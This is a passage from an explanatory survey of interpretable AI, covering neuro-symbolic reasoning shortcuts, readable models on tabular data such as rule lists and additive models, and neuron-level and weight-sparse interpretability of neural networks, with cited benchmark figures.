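In 2022 Tanmay Gupta and Aniruddha Kembhavi avoided the fixed list with VisProg, a system in which GPT-3 turns a question into a short program whose steps call pretrained vision models. A step can request any object that a phrase can describe. ViperGPT, from 2023, does the same in Python. To work out how many muffins each child in a photograph should get, its program finds the muffins and the children, then divides the number of muffins by the number of children.

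VisProg scored 50.5% on a sample of GQA questions, while the question-answering network it calls scored 47.8% alone. ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for its main vision model. Neither system was trained on GQA, and both scored well below the Neural State Machine, which was. Errors accumulate over a program's steps, as they do over a long chain of rules.

Among later systems, VADAR (2025) has language-model agents write new functions when the supplied ones are not enough. Visual Program Distillation (2024) instead runs programs like ViperGPT's to produce worked examples, then trains a single vision-language model on them. The model keeps some of the accuracy, but it answers without running a program, so it no longer has a trace that determines the answer.

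### Right answers from wrong symbols

Even with a suitable vocabulary, a network may attach the names to the wrong things. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse reasoning shortcuts, in which a system reaches the right final answer through symbols that carry the wrong meaning. Suppose a driving system has the rule that a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and trains on pictures labelled only "stop" or "go". The network might learn this:

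| In the picture | What the network reports | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Red light | Red light | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop |
| Neither | Neither | Go |

Every action is correct, so training does not change the network, and more pictures of the same kinds would not help. The mistake becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when a pedestrian was in the road.

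Even in the ordinary car, the trace is false, because it lists a red light as the reason when the car stops for a pedestrian. Each logical step is valid, so someone who checked only the reasoning would find no fault. A formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would not protect pedestrians either. The leaf system has the same weakness. Its rules for elm and wild cherry treat "toothed" and "oval" identically, so a network trained only on species names could swap the two.

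Weaker supervision allows cruder shortcuts. Marra and colleagues describe a three-image version of digit addition whose only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network can meet this requirement on every example by reading every image as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0.

### When shortcuts exist

Shortcuts are possible when the rules give the same answer for several combinations of symbols and the network is flexible enough to report the wrong one. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, count the possible shortcuts like this:

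Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

Here g is the true combination of symbols in a picture, α is one possible reading, meaning a way of turning true combinations into reported ones, and β(g) is the answer the rules give for g. The bracket is 1 if α produces the right answer on all the training data and 0 otherwise. The final −1 removes the correct reading from the count.

Under the driving rule, "neither" must map to itself, because no other combination gives "go". Each of the other three combinations can map to any of those three, so 3³ = 27 readings fit the rule, and 26 of them are shortcuts. If each of the four combinations required a different action, there would be no shortcuts.

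More varied data can remove shortcuts in some tasks. Suppose a network reads each digit image separately and trains on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 readings fit both sums, and 59 of them are wrong. If the network also trains on 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, only the correct reading fits.

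When a shortcut is possible, networks often learn it, though not always. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained systems on every combination of two digits and kept 30 near-perfect runs per method. When one network saw both images together, 96.7% of the DeepProbLog runs, 82.9% of the semantic loss runs and all of the Logic Tensor Networks runs used a shortcut. No runs used a shortcut when the network read each image separately, as in the original DeepProbLog experiments.

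Developers can look for shortcuts before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces them to symmetries in the rules, such as two symbols that can trade places without changing any answer, and gives a procedure for checking whether the rules allow only the intended reading.

### What removes shortcuts, and what that costs

Reading each object separately takes little effort when the objects are already in separate images. In a street scene, a person or a detection network has to outline the objects first, and the network will sometimes be wrong.

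Training on several tasks at once also helps, because it penalizes a wrong reading of the symbols unless that reading gives the right answer in every task, but it requires labels for each task. The most direct remedy is to label the symbols. The table shows F1 scores for DeepProbLog from the 2023 experiments. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum here is 100.

| Training | Answers | Symbols |
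|---|---|---|
| Sums of a few digits | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Sums and products of the same digits | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Sums, with only 16 of the 100 digit pairs | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| The same, with digit labels and two penalties | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Driving scenes | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving scenes, with symbol labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

With only 16 pairs, training on digit labels alone gave a symbol score of 0.1. The score rose to 96.2 only after Marconato and colleagues also penalised the network for failing to reconstruct the images and for using too few of the digits.

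The driving scenes are real, and 21 yes/no symbols describe each one. Labelling the symbols made them much more accurate but lowered the score for the car's actions by about three points. A benchmark that scored only the actions would therefore rank the system with the worse symbols higher. A network with labelled concepts and a learned final layer instead of rules scored slightly higher than labelled DeepProbLog on both actions (70.8) and symbols (62.1), but nothing guarantees that its actions obey the traffic rules.

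In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of symbols, and 21 yes/no symbols have about 2.1 million combinations. Far fewer labels may be enough when the concepts look clearly different. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) compares each new image with a labelled example of each concept. One example per concept raised DeepProbLog's symbol score from 4% to 96% on a version of the 16-pair task, and from 25% to 94% on a test with geometric patterns. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster inside the network. In their 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues report that neither examples of this kind nor full labels prevented all shortcuts on the driving scenes.

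When labels are too expensive, a system can at least show which symbols are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, to find different readings that all give correct answers. In the driving task, their readings would differ for pedestrians and red lights but match for green lights. People can then distrust the symbols whose readings differ, or label only those.

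None of this is necessary if users only want final answers on the task the system trained for, because shortcuts do not make those answers less accurate and they still follow the rules. But such users have little reason to prefer a readable system.

### Prompted models in place of trained ones

Training on final answers can attach the wrong meanings to symbols. One alternative is to get the symbols from a model that has already learned what the words mean. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five benchmarks. It compared Scallop and ISED, which train a network through a symbolic program, with foundation models that supplied the symbols to the same kind of program. The foundation models had no extra training, only a prompt with two to nine examples for each kind of symbol.

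| Benchmark | Scallop | ISED | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum5: add five handwritten digits | 97.5% | 92.3% | 86.0% (GPT-4o) |
| HWF5: evaluate handwritten arithmetic | 96.6% | 2.3% | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |
| Leaf: name the plant | 81.1% | 82.3% | 50.9% (GPT-4o) |
| CLUTRR: work out family relationships from a text | 40.0% | not tested | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |
| CLEVR: answer questions about objects | 75.0% | not tested | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL 72B) |

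The trained systems were more accurate on handwriting and leaves, by 11 to 31 percentage points. The prompted systems were more accurate on family relationships, by 39 points, and on CLEVR, by 15. The prompted systems also improved with model size. On CLEVR, accuracy rose from 25% with the 3-billion-weight Qwen model to 90% with the 72-billion-weight one, but on leaves it rose only from 21.5% to 39%.

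The gap on Sum5 comes from small differences in accuracy on single digits. If errors are independent, 86% accuracy on five digits means reading about 97% of single digits correctly, while Scallop's 97.5% means about 99.5%. Stein and colleagues argue that the trained networks had partly learned the peculiarities of each dataset. In one example, a digit labeled 2 looked more like a 1, and only Scallop read it as a 2.

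Their noise test supports this explanation. Adding 3% random noise, too little to make the images hard to see, lowered accuracy on HWF5 by 21 points for the trained system and 6 for the prompted one. On leaves, the trained system lost 11 points and the prompted one lost 6. On Sum5, the trained system's accuracy fell below the prompted one's when noise was added.

The leaf program was a decision tree that used a leaf's margin, shape and texture, much like the leaf key at the start. The dataset has no labels for these features, so Stein and colleagues recruited ten people online to judge whether Scallop's readings were right. They chose 15 disputed readings for each feature, all from leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and Gemini had not.

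| | Margin | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements that Scallop was wrong | 58.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Agreement between people (0 = chance, 1 = full) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

So people usually rejected the margins and shapes that had led Scallop to the right species, and they could not agree on texture. The sample was small, the judges were not botanists, and the leaves came only from cases where Gemini had failed, so the figures do not measure how often Scallop's symbols are wrong overall. But they suggest that Scallop outperformed Gemini on these leaves because the program needed features that the photographs did not clearly show, and training taught the network to report whichever features led to the right name. In a similar check on CLEVR, also limited to questions that only Scallop got right, its symbols were correct in just 14% of cases.

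The program itself helped Gemini stay accurate as the family and CLEVR questions became longer, while Gemini did worse when it reasoned in words.

These models date from early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the gaps on handwriting have probably narrowed. The gap on leaves may last longer, because even a better model cannot detect a texture that the photograph doesn't show. Pretrained models can also misread what is visible, and the overview by Marconato and colleagues cites findings that these models miss some basic visual concepts.

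People still wrote the programs and chose the symbols for all five benchmarks. When Stein and colleagues had ChatGPT write code for a CLEVR question, the code was wrong. They regard choosing the symbols and the program as the main problem left to solve.

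## Readable models on tabular data

Tabular data mostly avoids the problem of choosing symbols and attaching them to the world. A table has one row per patient, loan or apartment and one column per feature, and somebody has already decided what each column means. The entry under "age" is an age in every row. In a photograph, a single pixel has no such meaning, because even one tooth on the edge of a leaf spans dozens of pixels, and the pixels along the edge all change if the leaf moves ten pixels to the left. In text, a "not" can reverse the meaning of a word several places away. Readable models have done much better on tables than on images or text, and some researchers argue that on tables they usually lose little or no accuracy.

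### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's denial

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman, who had just introduced random forests, wrote that accuracy "generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. A random forest, which combines the predictions of hundreds of trees, is usually more accurate, but nobody can follow that many trees at once.

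In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that models of structured data with meaningful features must sacrifice accuracy to be interpretable. On such data, she argues, neural networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules if the columns are well prepared.

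Rudin's own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection results, repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1890s. On the same data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. A team could also train a black box on the corrected data, so this mainly supports building a readable model along the way. But she reports that the most accurate models in the project were small and readable.

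Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that Breiman saw a conflict because the simple models of his day were poor. His tree-building program, CART, picked the best question for the first branch, then the best for each branch below, and never went back to see whether a different first question would have given a better tree. Newer programs look for the best small model overall by minimising

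share of training examples misclassified + λ × size of the model.

If λ is 0.01 and size means the number of rules, another rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the examples. According to Rudin, the older step-by-step methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate.

### Many good models, some of them simple

Breiman also supplied the idea on which Rudin's main argument rests. He noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, and named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set contains all the models that come close to the best:

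R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the family of models under consideration, L(f) is the loss of model f, f* is the model with the lowest loss, and ε is the extra loss the user will accept.

When outcomes are noisy, many different models can score almost equally well. Suppose 30% of people with a certain record are arrested again, and nothing in the data separates them from the other 70%. A model that predicts a probability of 0.30 for everyone in this group has an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A cruder model that predicts 0.35 has an error of 0.21 + 0.05² = 0.2125, only about 1% more, because chance accounts for nearly all of the error in both.

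The argument also depends on simple models being able to approximate complicated ones. Suppose a good model relates risk to age by a wavy curve, and a step function with four steps stays close to that curve. If the Rashomon set is large enough to include every model that close to the curve, it includes the step function. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which such simpler models provably exist.

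Recognising objects in photographs meets neither condition. The photograph determines the correct label, so a better model can remove almost all of the error, and no short rule about pixels is nearly as accurate as a good network. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate vision and language for this reason.

Even when a simple model is known to exist for a noisy table, finding it can be very slow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) offers a rule of thumb for deciding whether to try. If several unrelated algorithms get similar scores, the Rashomon set is probably large. The argument also shows only that a simple model exists within ε of the best one. That may be accurate enough for a hospital, but a leaderboard can rank models by differences much smaller than ε.

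### Three rules and a secret score

COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a rule list that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. If the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
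3. If the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list and COMPAS had similar accuracy and similar rates of false positives and false negatives. Both were wrong about a third of the time, as one would expect if chance plays a large part in who is arrested.

CORELS finds a rule list and proves that no other list scores better on its formula. This took less than a minute on the Florida data because the program can reject whole groups of lists without testing each one. For example, if the first two rules of a list already make more mistakes than the best complete list so far, no later rule can undo those mistakes, so the program skips every list that begins with those two rules.

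A short form is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3% for a form with three answers.

The comparison is weak evidence about deep learning because experts designed COMPAS by hand. COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. Unable to inspect it, journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the linear model could use race even if COMPAS does not.

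### Adding up curves

Rule lists force each person into one of a few groups. A generalized additive model can make finer distinctions and stay readable. It has the form

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where x₁ to xₙ are the columns, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve that a person can look at on a chart. In a linear model every curve has to be a straight line. In an additive model, the risk of arrest can fall with age and then level off.

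When the model predicts a probability, the sum s is in log-odds, and 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts it to a probability. Suppose a model of deaths from pneumonia has a constant of −3.0, and a patient's age adds 1.2, low blood pressure adds 0.6 and asthma subtracts 0.4. The sum is −1.6, which gives a predicted risk of death of 17%. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero, which raises this patient's predicted risk to 23% without changing the rest of the model.

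Microsoft researchers present explainable boosting machines in *InterpretML* (2019). These models learn such curves through boosting, a technique from black-box models that builds many small trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. Ordinary boosting lets a tree combine any columns, which makes the effects of the columns hard to separate. An explainable boosting machine gives each tree a single column, takes the columns in turn, and makes very small corrections so that the order of the columns hardly matters. It then adds up all the trees for age to get one curve for age. It can also include terms for pairs of columns, such as age and blood pressure, which a person can view as heat maps.

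*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many columns jointly. An extreme case is an alarm that sounds when exactly one or all three of its three switches are on. If each switch is independently on half the time, knowing the state of one or two switches gives no information about the alarm, so single-column curves and pairwise terms cannot predict it.

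### Why asthma seemed to protect people

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. According to a summary by Verma and Gill, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

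The project still rejected the network. A separate program had learned readable rules from the data, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research explains the pattern in a talk (Caruana (2017)). People with asthma tended to seek care sooner, and doctors considered them at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often sent them to intensive care. This treatment made them more likely to survive, but a hospital that relied on the model might have withheld it. The network had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could look it up, and nobody knew what similar patterns the network contained. In the logistic regression, the team could change the weight on asthma.

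The network's test score could not have revealed the danger, because asthma patients in the test data had also received fast treatment, so the pattern made the predictions more accurate. Removing the pattern would probably lower the score on those data but make the model safer to use.

The lower AUC of logistic regression was a real disadvantage. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) accept that researchers often have to choose between accuracy and intelligibility. They use additive models with pairwise terms to get more of both. On the pneumonia data, their model reached an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest.

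The curves revealed other patterns like the one for asthma. Caruana (2022) reports that histories of chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk, and that the curves jumped suddenly at round numbers, which almost always results from human habits or policies. Whether such a pattern is a fault depends on how the model is used. An insurer wants to know who will die under normal care, so it can use the original model, but a hospital deciding whom to admit has to repair the model first.

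### Readable models on the benchmarks

For years, tabular benchmarks mainly compared two kinds of black box, large tree ensembles and deep networks. In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux tested both on 45 datasets and found that tree-based models performed better on medium-sized tables of about 10,000 rows. Networks performed worse with uninformative columns and with outcomes that change abruptly, for instance at a legal age limit. But the best models consisted of hundreds or thousands of trees, so the result did not show that readable models could outperform deep networks.

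Direct tests of readable models have had mixed results. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with five black boxes on 20 datasets and found the additive models competitive. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a larger comparison, tested 16 models on 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053. Each model was tuned, and its best versions were combined. In the table, the ratings are Elo scores, as in chess, and the last column gives the average percentage by which the best model's error on each dataset was lower than the listed model's.

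| Model | Kind | Elo | Gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1489 | 7.6% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | Many trees | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | Weighted sum | 919 | 30.6% |

At these ratings, the explainable boosting machine would beat LightGBM in about one comparison in five. It still rated higher than the random forest, Breiman's own example of a model that gains accuracy through complexity. The linear model rated far lower, which supports Rudin's view that a straight line is too simple a standard for readable models. But the table is hard to reconcile with the idea that making a model readable usually doesn't hurt its performance, because restricting boosting to one or two columns at a time regularly made it slightly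 worse.

Other additive models may give up less accuracy to be readable. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) built one from smooth curves and terms for every pair of columns. On 300 datasets, it ranked in the top third of more than 30 models. They also removed a connected region of the data from training, such as a range of ages and incomes, and tested the model on that region. Across 40 datasets, its accuracy fell significantly less than LightGBM's. They attribute this to its smooth curves, so the advantage may not extend to explainable boosting machines, whose curves are step functions.

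Which readable model to use depends on the task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. When choosing between two classes, no method led consistently and the scores overlapped heavily, which is broadly consistent with the Rashomon argument. Methods that search for especially small models took considerably longer to train.

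### Pretrained networks take the lead

Since 2025, networks pretrained on many tables have changed how models compare on tabular data. The best known is TabPFN, from Prior Labs, which learns from computer-generated tables. A user supplies a table of examples with known outcomes, along with new rows whose outcomes are unknown. The network predicts those outcomes without changing its weights, much as a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt.

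The first version of TabPFN handled 1,000 rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes a version with 220 million weights that handles up to a million. Its Elo rating on the TabArena datasets is 1866, against 1474 for RealMLP and 1404 for LightGBM, so it would beat LightGBM in about 93% of comparisons. These ratings are not comparable with those of 2025, which came from a smaller field of models. The new comparison also leaves out the explainable boosting machine.

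This result contradicts part of Rudin's argument. In 2025 Rudin wrote that neural networks had not improved results on many noisy problems "because they can't", since many models were already about as good as possible. Pretrained networks now lead on TabArena as a whole, and many of its datasets are noisy, including records of loan defaults and of customers leaving a bank.

The size of the lead is more favourable to her. The best model's error was on average 16.4% below LightGBM's and 7.0% below TabPFN-3.5's. On a dataset where the best AUC is 0.900, those gaps would mean AUCs of 0.880 for LightGBM and 0.892 for TabPFN-3.5. A bank with millions of customers may want that improvement, while a hospital may prefer a model in which it can find another rule like the asthma one.

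Other models still outperform pretrained networks on some kinds of tabular data. *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets, some of which required predictions for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital. The pretrained networks available in June were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows, but boosted trees and ordinary networks did better on larger tables and new groups. TabPFN-3.5 has since taken first place overall and narrowed those gaps. Tuned ordinary networks still lead on new groups, future dates and very large tables, and no readable model ranks first overall or in any of these areas.

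### Can people read the larger ones?

Rudin ties readability to size, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. The three-rule list is well within that limit. In a tree with thousands of branching points, a doctor can still follow one patient's path. But to learn whether asthma ever lowers the risk, the doctor would have to find every branching point that tests for asthma, perhaps hundreds, and compare the two branches below each one. Long rule lists are no easier to understand. The fortieth rule applies only to cases that the first 39 missed, so nobody can understand it without knowing those rules too. Even full-time specialists struggled with a rule base the size of XCON's.

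Additive models stay easier to read as columns are added, since a table with 100 columns gives 100 charts but asthma still has only one. Pairwise terms make them harder to read, because 100 columns form 4,950 pairs and a model like that of Dimitriadis and colleagues has a surface for each. Related columns also make the charts harder to interpret. If a table contains both age and years since retirement, training may split one effect between the two, and neither chart then shows all of it.

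Experiments suggest that users can misunderstand even small models. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use explanation tools, including the charts from an explainable boosting machine. Many of the data scientists trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe them.

Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments, published in 2021, in which about 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its inputs and prediction. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimate for a new apartment. However, seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more closely when it was right. It also made them worse at noticing large mistakes, such as an absurd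 price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, possibly because they had too much information to take in. The participants were members of the public recruited online, whereas the people who questioned the asthma rule knew how hospitals treat asthma.

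## The cost of building interpretability into a neural network

Rudin's argument for readable models does not cover text and photographs, where large networks far outperform them. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the networks readable, either by studying them after training or by changing the training. Changes to training can add very little computation or multiply it a thousandfold, depending mainly on how much of the network a person should be able to follow.

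### Superposition

A network would be easier to interpret if each of its units, or neurons, stood for one concept, but a layer with 4,096 neurons could then represent only 4,096 concepts. A layer can instead represent each concept as a direction, which is a pattern of outputs across many neurons. Two concepts do not interfere if their directions are perpendicular, but a layer with d neurons has room for only d directions that are all perpendicular to one another.

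It holds far more directions that are nearly perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. By a standard probability argument, d dimensions have room for at least

e^(dε²/4)

directions if no two may overlap by more than ε. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 28,000 directions for an overlap of 0.1 and about 6 × 10^17 for an overlap of 0.2.

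The smallest case has three concepts and two neurons:

| Concept in the text | Output of neuron 1 | Output of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The next layer scores a concept by multiplying each neuron's output by the matching number in that concept's row, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If the text contains only Hebrew, the neurons output 1 and 0, so Hebrew scores 1 and the other two concepts score −0.5, which becomes zero. If the text contains both Hebrew and DNA sequences, the outputs for the two add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and Hebrew and DNA each score only about 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

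Researchers call this arrangement superposition. It lets a network store more concepts than it has neurons, but it makes the neurons hard to interpret. Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so no short label describes it.

Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for humans to interpret. Its researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's outputs as a sum of a few directions from a long list. They obtained more than 4,000 directions from a layer of 512 neurons, and many of these directions matched recognisable concepts.

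A sparse autoencoder is applied to a network that has already been trained, and its list of directions only approximates what that network computes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, warn that explanations built on such tools may partly reflect the abstractions that researchers chose. The explanations can also be very large. The paper cites one method that needed thousands of parts and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour.

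Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that ordinary training never requires a network to work in the way a later explanation describes. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from a layer's outputs whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains that information, but the network may not use it. Similarly, a language model's written reasoning can be plausible even if it did not produce the answer.

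### Are the neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. The best-known example, a circuit in an image network, seemed to spread a car detector across several unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit, reports that nothing later in the network uses the combination. Smaller networks had coarser neurons than larger ones, such as one for all cars instead of one for each of many kinds, but they did not pack unrelated things together.

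Counting positive and negative outputs separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that appear to mix concepts seem to have one concept that spread during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

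Other research points the same way. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the directions from sparse autoencoders do. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron adds to the output instead of only what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron responds both to a password-cracking tool and to the fourth Gospel, which looks like a mixture until one sees that it adds the name "John" in both cases. (The tool is John the Ripper.)

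The number of neurons that have one job depends on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the researcher includes. Cammarata acknowledges this by calling the essay a working hypothesis. The companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the labels more directly. It gave a judge model short descriptions of neurons, and the judge could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

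Labelling the neurons does not explain an answer if too many of them contribute to it. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron outputs in the specialised parts of one model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. In the LessWrong post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per label, a person would need more than three days to read the labels for one token in the largest version.

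The new findings make large networks look more decomposable, in Lipton's sense, than researchers had thought, but no closer to simulatable. Labels can be useful even without a full explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. These neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

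### Networks with almost every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in which most weights had to be exactly zero. After each step of gradient descent, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually kept fewer, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. A neuron with few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many other neurons.

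Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks. In each task, the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could still do it with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. They froze every other part at its average output so that it carried no information about the example.

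The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit from the network badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How one circuit closes a string

A string in Python can open with a single or a double quotation mark and has to close with the same kind. Suppose the code so far is

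print("hello

and the network has to choose the closing mark. The circuit for this has two stages.

1. In the first layer, one neuron gives a positive output for an opening mark of either kind. Another gives a positive output for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. In a later layer, an attention head copies the type of mark from the start of the string to the current position.

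An attention head multiplies a query from the current token by a key from each earlier token. It converts the products into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. In this circuit, the query is nearly constant, the key comes from the neuron that detects either mark, and the value comes from the neuron that distinguishes the two kinds.

Suppose the product is 6 at the opening mark and 0 at each of five other tokens. The opening mark's share is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + 5), or about 0.99. Suppose also that its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single mark. With a double mark, the head outputs about 0.99, which raises the score for a closing double mark. With a single mark, it outputs about −0.99, which raises the score for a closing single mark.

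The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. A node is a single neuron or channel that carries a number between parts of the network, and an edge is one nonzero weight. A person can work through every calculation in this circuit by hand, which nobody could do for the whole network.

Understanding another of the network's circuits revealed a fault. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the network detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the tokens so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. The average for two opening brackets falls from 0.2 over 10 tokens to 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would fail on long nested lists. It did, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability.

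Even these circuits each took a researcher about a day, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they studied closely because they looked simple. On harder tasks, many nodes still had more than one role. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that a stricter test than freezing parts at their average would replace each supposedly irrelevant part's output with any value it takes on ordinary text. In early experiments, this test was much harder for the circuits to pass. Drori, who trained another weight-sparse model, warned in 2026 that circuits of this kind may be easy to interpret but unfaithful to the network.

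### Why sparsity costs so much

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Much of this overhead comes from hardware. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in all its other circuits. Zeros scattered through a block barely speed up the fast circuits, because the chip still has to load and multiply them.

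Chips can exploit zeros more easily when they follow a regular pattern, but the pattern that current chips support, two zeros in every four weights, at most doubles the speed. Gao and colleagues argue that a specialized chip would not close the gap either, since it would need extra space for wiring that can connect any weight to any arithmetic unit. Training is also inefficient, because the program computes a gradient for every weight, including those it then sets to zero, and many neurons stop responding altogether.

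In the earlier table, the scaling law predicts a loss of 1.955 for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If a readable model needed a hundred times the computation to match an ordinary one, training it with the same number of operations would give a predicted loss of 2.131, which an ordinary model would reach with 1.2 × 10^22.

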